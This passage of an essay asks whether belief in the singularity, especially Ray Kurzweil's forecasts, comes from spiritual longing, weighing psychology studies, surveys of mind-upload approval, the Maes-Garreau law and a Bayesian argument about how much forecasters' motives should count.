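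Other believers welcome the technology. In 2006 a group of Latter-day Saints founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association, which is independent of their church. Their theology makes the technology easier to accept than it would be for most Christians. Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, taught that spirit is a fine kind of matter, that God was once as we are now, and that people can become like him. On that view, raising the dead is a physical process that somebody has to carry out, and members of the association think God may expect people to help with whatever tools they can build. Kurzweil's claim that humans will one day produce something like God would shock Warren, while a Mormon transhumanist would mainly object that God already exists.

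There is also a Christian Transhumanist Association, whose website quotes Dante's line about "that transhuman change". O'Gieblyn went to Florida to meet Christopher Benek, a Presbyterian pastor who chaired its board and had argued on television that Christians might one day evangelise artificial intelligences. She had thought she was alone in connecting transhumanism with biblical prophecy, and was startled to find a pastor doing it.

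O'Gieblyn later appeared on the association's podcast. The episode notes, *Meghan O'Gieblyn's Strange Journey into Transhumanism* (Redding and O'Gieblyn, 2017), describe losing faith as losing a story in which history matters, a kind of story that both Christianity and transhumanism offer. O'Gieblyn had used the same similarity to explain why a lonely former believer was won over by Kurzweil's book. Her hosts saw it as a reason to think that a Christian could accept the technology and keep the faith, much as Fedorov had when he argued that God meant people to raise the dead by their own work.

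## Is spiritual longing behind the belief, and would it count against it?

O'Gieblyn says Kurzweil's book took the place of the faith she had lost. Many critics assume the same is true of Kurzweil and most of his readers. *Singularity Watch* (2008), an item in the American religious magazine First Things, carried a complaint about people who predict marvels within a period "so conveniently short it offers themselves hope of life everlasting". A blogger for the magazine asked in *The "Rapture" and the "Singularity" Have Much in Common* whether "the same impetuses" were behind both beliefs.

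An advocate writing as Singularity Utopia replied in *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* (2011) that the singularity is the opposite of religion because it rests on confidence in human powers, not supernatural ones. That may be true of the idea, but it doesn't answer the critics, who are asking why people find the idea so easy to believe.

The critics hypothesize that people expect the singularity because they want what religion used to promise. If that is right, several things should follow.

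- People who feel threatened, or have just been thinking about death, should believe in it more strongly.
- People who already expect an afterlife should find it less attractive.
- Forecasters should choose dates that they can hope to live to see, above all for inventions that would save their lives.
- People who expect the singularity soon should also expect it to be good.

The last prediction has obvious exceptions. Vinge thought the singularity was near and might kill everyone, and Hinton and Bengio take an intelligence explosion seriously because it frightens them. A critic can answer that religions foretell disasters too, but if hope and dread both confirm the hypothesis, it is hard to see what could count against it. The other three predictions are therefore better tests.

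### Aeroplanes, rowers and thoughts of death

Psychologists have tested something close to the first prediction. According to the theory of compensatory control, people who feel they have little control over their lives look for reassurance that something else is in control. For religious believers, this can be God. In his University of Amsterdam doctoral thesis, *Start making sense*, Rutjens (2012) suggests that for secular people it can be human progress. The thesis includes four studies he published with two colleagues in 2010.

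In the first study, young people recalled a recent event, such as a computer failure or a missed train. Half chose an event they could not control, and half chose one they could. They then read a short essay arguing that progress is an illusion and rated its author. Those who had recalled an event they could not control rated the author more harshly. To test whether a bad mood could explain this, the second study had some participants read a critical essay about the Dutch railways instead. Thinking about an uncontrollable future made people harsher towards the critic of progress but did not affect their ratings of the critic of the railways.

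In the third study, Rutjens gave questionnaires to 25 students on a flight and 18 on a campus. The passengers felt less in control than the students on campus and believed more in progress. Their religious beliefs were no stronger, but none of the 43 students considered themselves religious.

In *Scientific faith* (2013), Farias, Newheiser and colleagues reported similar experiments on belief in science, by which they meant the view that science is the best or only guide to reality. One experiment compared competitive rowers at a training session with rowers within an hour of a race. In the other, university staff and students wrote about either their own death or dental pain.

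| Experiment | People | What they rated | Under threat | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a loss of control (Rutjens) | 36 | Author of an attack on progress, 1–9 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Imagining an uncontrollable future (Rutjens) | about half of 155 | The same author, 1–9 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| On a plane or on campus (Rutjens) | 43 | Belief in progress, 1–7 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Before a race or in training (Farias and colleagues) | 100 | Belief in science, 1–6 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
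| Writing about death or dental pain (Farias and colleagues) | 60 | Belief in science, 1–6 | 3.9 | 3.4 |

Rutjens came closest to Kurzweil's subject in his fourth study. He asked 96 people to rank five fields of research by how much money they deserved, after making some of them feel powerless. That group gave stem cells and nanotechnology an average rank of 2.1, higher than the other group's 2.6. He then asked 43 of the participants to draw lines showing how they expected things to change by 2100. The powerless group's line for technology rose by 18 millimetres and the other group's by 14. The difference was larger for moral progress, where the powerless group's line rose by 7 millimetres and the other group's by 1.

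These effects are fairly large, but the samples are small, and published small studies tend to overestimate effects. The passengers and rowers were also not randomly assigned to the plane or the race. Farias and colleagues admit that rowers about to compete may simply have been thinking about their scientific training methods.

Later attempts to repeat related experiments have also failed. Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues (2018) tested 829 people in the United States and the Netherlands and could not reproduce a well-known finding that a loss of control increases belief in a controlling God. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Richard Klein and colleagues had 21 laboratories repeat a classic experiment on thoughts of death with more than 2,000 people, and they did not find the original effect either. Neither group tested belief in progress or science, but both tested methods that the smaller studies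 rely on.

Even if the results hold up, general faith in progress is not the same as belief in Kurzweil's thesis. One of Rutjens's statements was that in two decades we will live in a better world. Many people who have never heard of the singularity would agree, and someone who expects an intelligence explosion to end in disaster would disagree. Farias and colleagues' scale includes the statement that science can solve all the tasks human beings face, which sounds more like Kurzweil. But they point out that a person can have complete confidence in science and still be deeply pessimistic about the future. A direct test would remind half of a group about death, then ask everyone when they expect machines to match people and how likely they think it is that people will merge with machines by 2045.

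A loss of control also seems to strengthen beliefs of almost any kind. In-Mind's *Sense-making through science* lists studies in which losing control increased belief in God, conspiracy theories, superstitions, stereotypes and patterns that weren't there. Among the beliefs that may comfort people, Farias and colleagues mention the theory of evolution, which is true, as well as intelligent design.

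Some evidence suggests that the comfort is real. *Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour* (Meijers and Rutjens, 2014) reports four experiments in which people who read about science advancing rapidly became less inclined to behave in environmentally friendly ways. According to Pacific Standard's *Faith in Scientific Progress Decreases Eco-Friendly Behavior*, these readers also seemed to see the world as less disorderly. A reader of *The Singularity Is Near* might well feel the same relief. *Things will get better* (2009), which Rutjens co-wrote, describes three experiments on whether faith in progress protects people from anxiety about death.

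### Who approves of mind uploading?

Mind uploading is the part of Kurzweil's programme most like an afterlife. Psychologists in Helsinki studied what people think of it in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018). Across four studies, 952 people read a story about a scientist who lets tiny machines replace his neurons one at a time. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside a computer. The participants then said whether he had acted rightly.

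Laakasuo and colleagues measured fear of death in only one of the four studies, among 221 people at a library. People with a greater fear of death approved more of the scientist, but the link was weak. Each extra point of death anxiety went with about 0.15 of a point more approval, both on seven-point scales. After the researchers allowed for concern with moral purity and sensitivity to sexual disgust, the figure fell to 0.11, and they could no longer rule out chance. An extra point of interest in science fiction went with about 0.29 of a point more approval, and that result held in their other studies. *Who Wants to Enhance Their Cognitive Abilities?*, a 2023 paper on improving the brain by other means, also found that keen readers and viewers of science fiction were more willing to do this.

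Familiarity with the idea predicts approval better than fear of death does. The simpler explanation is that the idea seems less strange to people who have seen it in many films, although it is also possible that people who fear death read more science fiction.

Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues found more support for the second prediction in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023). They gave a similar story to 1,007 people. Those who thought death was the end gave the scientist's decision an average approval of 4.58 out of 7, compared with 4.21 among those who were unsure and 3.91 among those who believed in some form of afterlife. People who felt strongly that their own lives mattered in the universe also approved less, whatever they believed about an afterlife.

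We would expect that pattern if uploading appealed to people with no other hope of surviving death. But not needing something is no reason to condemn it, and Laakasuo and colleagues offer another explanation. They think believers may see the scientist's act as suicide, or as taking a decision that belongs to God. If so, the gap reflects believers' objections more than atheists' longings. The analysis was exploratory, meaning the team had not committed in advance to what they would test.

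Someone could also think the scientist did nothing wrong and still be certain that nobody will ever upload a mind. Two earlier studies that Laakasuo and colleagues summarise address the question more directly. In one, highly religious people thought medical immortality less plausible than other people did. In the other, the prospect of a much longer life made atheists less afraid of death, while talk of an immortal soul did not. For some atheists, longer life seems to offer some of the comfort that heaven offers believers.

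Michael Laakasuo told PsyPost in *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (2021) that his team had confirmed the link between sexual disgust and attitudes toward mind upload "over and over again" but still could not make sense of it. It would be odd for sexual disgust to predict these attitudes so reliably if they came mainly from a longing for immortality.

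Surveys of transhumanists suggest much the same thing as the afterlife study and have a similar weakness. Most members polled by the World Transhumanist Association in the 2000s were secular, though a sizeable minority called themselves religious or spiritual. This could be because transhumanism serves as a substitute for religion and so attracts people without one, or because it recruits mainly among programmers and scientists, who are less religious than average. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing transhumanists with other programmers and finding out how many had lost a faith and how many never had one.

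### Do forecasters date AI just before their own deaths?

The most direct test for wishful thinking is to compare the forecasts with the forecasters' ages. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that several of her male colleagues hoped to upload their brains. In 1993 she gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, she had gathered all the public predictions of uploading she could find, and every predicted date matched the year in which the forecaster would turn seventy.

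Maes didn't keep her data. Kevin Kelly took up the idea in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (Kelly, 2007) and named it after her and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope. The Maes-Garreau law holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's own lifetime, and the suspicion behind it is that they tend to fall near the end of that lifetime. Even on the generous assumption that everyone lives to 100, only about half of the singularity predictions Kelly collected fell within the forecaster's lifetime, which is weak support for the law.

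Stuart Armstrong, who later organised the grading of Kurzweil's predictions, and Kaj Sotala tested the law on a larger collection in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They had 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and in 55 cases they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 of those 55 predictions, or 22%, fell within five years before or after the forecaster's expected death. An eleven-year window would have contained the same share by chance if the dates had been spread evenly over fifty years.

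Another way to test the law is to compare forecasters' ages. If the law holds, older forecasters should predict shorter waits, because AI must arrive sooner for them to live to see it. In AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, the correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait is −0.017, which is practically zero. This second analysis is reassuring because Armstrong and Sotala's paper contains at least one mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced another of the paper's conclusions, that experts' predictions look just like amateurs', to a spreadsheet error, and both Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

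The law therefore seems to fail for human-level AI. But a machine that can do a person's job doesn't save anyone's life, and AI Impacts suggests that the effect might be much stronger for events that would, such as uploading or the singularity. The well-documented test didn't cover those events. The only evidence on them is a recollection of Maes's lost data on uploading and Kelly's weak result.

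Kelly also saw that people might fit the law without fearing death. He thinks we find it hard to imagine the world after we are gone, so we place the future we picture within our own lifetimes. Others suspect a professional motive. A forecaster who says that AI is fifteen to twenty-five years away makes the work sound important but will probably have retired before anyone can check. This doesn't fit Kurzweil, who in 1999 gave a date thirty years away and hasn't moved it, though it is now within three years.

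When Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, an American man of his age could expect to live to about 78, which for him meant 2026. His date for human-level AI, 2029, is only three years later, so it fits the pattern under Armstrong and Sotala's five-year rule. But he would be 97 in 2045, his date for the singularity. If he had required each year's new computing to equal the capacity of the whole human race, rather than a billion times that capacity, his own figures would have put the singularity in the early 2030s. So if he was looking for the earliest date he could defend, he did not choose it.

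A critic can reply that Kurzweil doesn't need ordinary medicine to keep him alive until 2045, only until longevity escape velocity, and he has moved that date. In 2001 he expected medicine to reach it within ten years, when he would be in his early sixties. He now says 2032, when he will be 84. He has also pushed nanobots back by a decade, but in both cases the help would still arrive in time for him. If wishes shaped his forecasts, we would expect them to affect the dates on which his life depends, and those dates have moved while 2029 has not. This is the best evidence for wishful thinking in his forecasts. But it comes from one man and a couple of dates, and medicine has disappointed many forecasters who had nothing personal at stake.

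### What his life can show

Kurzweil is open about wanting to go on living. Silicon Valley Watcher's *Is the Singularity the elite geeks version of the Rapture* quotes a press report that he "intends to live for hundreds of years". He has also linked his interest in future technology to his father's death when Kurzweil was 22.

This shows that he has a motive, but not that the motive produced the belief, because many people lose a parent young and very few of them go on to chart the price of computers. To know how the loss affected his predictions, we would need to know what he would have predicted if his father had lived to ninety. He might have reached the same dates, since he already had a business reason to draw the charts, and Vinge reached a similar date with no comparable hope.

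Kurzweil's religious language is poor evidence about his private feelings. Cannon (2014), in *Ray Kurzweil and the Postsecularization Hypothesis*, argues that Kurzweil became famous as a thinker only after he began to write about spiritual machines and God. On this reading, Kurzweil talks about God because readers respond to it, so his language would be evidence about them. Cannon doesn't consider this a criticism. He thinks religion is evolving and Kurzweil is part of the process.

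### The genetic fallacy

Even if the critics are right and every believer in the singularity is a frightened person looking for a new heaven, the singularity might still happen. Judging a claim false because of where the belief in it came from is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dozing by the fire, when he dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. The dream was no reason to accept or reject the idea, which held up when chemists tested it.

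This is the usual defence against the charge of religion, and Yudkowsky was making it when he told Horgan that you can't forecast facts by psychoanalysing people. *Rapture of the Nerds, Not* and similar pieces, which reject the joke about the rapture, likewise argue that two predictions can resemble each other while only one has evidence behind it. Farias was careful on this point about his own results, saying in the University of Oxford's *'Belief in science' increases in stressful situations* that the belief he had studied "says nothing of the legitimacy of science itself".

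The resemblance to religious hope can give critics a reason to doubt Kurzweil's prediction if they treat it as a track record. People have promised an end to death for thousands of years, and so far all of them have been wrong, so we should initially be skeptical of the next such promise. The strength of this argument depends on which past cases we count. Kurzweil could also be grouped with people who said that technology would fulfil an ancient wish, and some of their predictions came true, including human flight and talking to someone on the other side of the world.

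### When motives do matter

A critic can accept all this and still say that Kurzweil's motive matters, because we partly have to take his word. If we could check his whole argument, as we can check a mathematical proof, it wouldn't matter whether he wanted the conclusion to be true.

Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions of AI depend almost entirely on expert judgement, which suggests that much of a forecast rests on trust. Experts judge well when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts the first human-level AI has neither advantage. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", steady progress from a great deal of work, from "insight", a new idea that nobody can schedule. Moore's law is the classic example of grind. A forecaster who predicts AI on the basis of cheap computing has to show that no further insight is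 needed, and Armstrong and Sotala say that many skip this step.

For forecasters without special expertise, they suggest imagining that the prediction came from someone else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber, and seeing whether it seems more or less convincing. Any difference shows how much the judgment depended on trust in the forecaster.

The test gives different results for different parts of Kurzweil's case. The data on computing prices pass completely, because the Unabomber could look up the same price lists. The milestone chart does less well, because someone had to decide which events in four billion years were important. The step from computing to working software also does less well, and the timetable for nanobots does even worse. The 86% score he gave his own predictions fails almost completely, since volunteers gave them only 42%. That gap is better evidence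 of bias than any story about his father, because it measures the bias directly, whatever his reasons.

Armstrong and Sotala credit Kurzweil on the same grounds. Unlike most people who predict AI, he makes intermediate predictions that others can check, so readers can judge him without guessing at his motives.

### What a wish does to the odds

We can use arithmetic to see how much a motive should change our minds. Suppose you give Kurzweil's thesis a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and then learn that a well-informed engineer believes it. Suppose also that engineers like her would endorse the thesis 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Her endorsement is three times as likely if the thesis is true, so your odds triple to 3 to 9, a 25% chance.

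Now you learn that 64% of these engineers want so badly to live forever that they would endorse the thesis whatever the evidence. Only the other 36% judge it as before. The chance of an endorsement if the thesis is true becomes

0.64 + 0.36 × 0.6 = 0.86

and if it is false

0.64 + 0.36 × 0.2 = 0.71

The ratio has fallen from 3 to about 1.2. The odds are now 1.2 to 9, and your belief rises only to about 12%.

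If you had already raised your confidence in the thesis to 25% on the engineer's word, learning about her motive should undo most of that increase, even though you have learned nothing about computers or brains. Kurzweil's critics are right on this point.

But wishful thinking is no reason to go below 10%. If all the engineers were wishful thinkers, the ratio would be exactly 1, and an endorsement would not be evidence either way. Their endorsement would lower the probability only if they were more likely to endorse the thesis when it was false than when it was true, and wanting to live forever doesn't make people do that.

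The same arithmetic applies when many clever people believe. If ten engineers reached their views independently, each with a ratio of 1.2, the ratios would multiply to about 6.2 and your belief would rise to 41%. But if all ten got the idea from Kurzweil's book, their beliefs together would be little more evidence than one engineer's. Horgan's reply about his clever Catholic friends works best against believers who share a source in this way.

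Spiritual longing doesn't affect evidence that other people can check. Suppose a measurement were three times more likely if the thesis were true than if it were false. It would raise your estimate of the thesis's probability from 10% to 25% even if the person who made the measurement longed for the thesis to be true, as long as someone without that longing could repeat it.

### Sceptics have motives too

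People also have reasons to want Kurzweil to be wrong. Either side can cite the study in which religious people found medical immortality less plausible, since a person who expects heaven loses little by thinking that technology will fail. An academic may fear looking foolish in front of colleagues who laugh at the subject. Someone who has spent years making peace with death may not want to learn that they didn't need to. A translator or a programmer may hope to keep their job.

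Anyone who discounts believers' views because of their motives has to do the same for sceptics. Suppose you again start at 10%, and an informed sceptic rejects the thesis. If that rejection is three times as likely when the thesis is false as when it is true, the odds fall from 1:9 to 1:27, and your belief drops to a little under 4%. If the sceptic would probably have rejected it anyway, and the ratio is only 1.2, your belief drops to about 8.5%. Neither the sceptic's dislike of the idea nor Kurzweil's grief changes how likely the singularity is.
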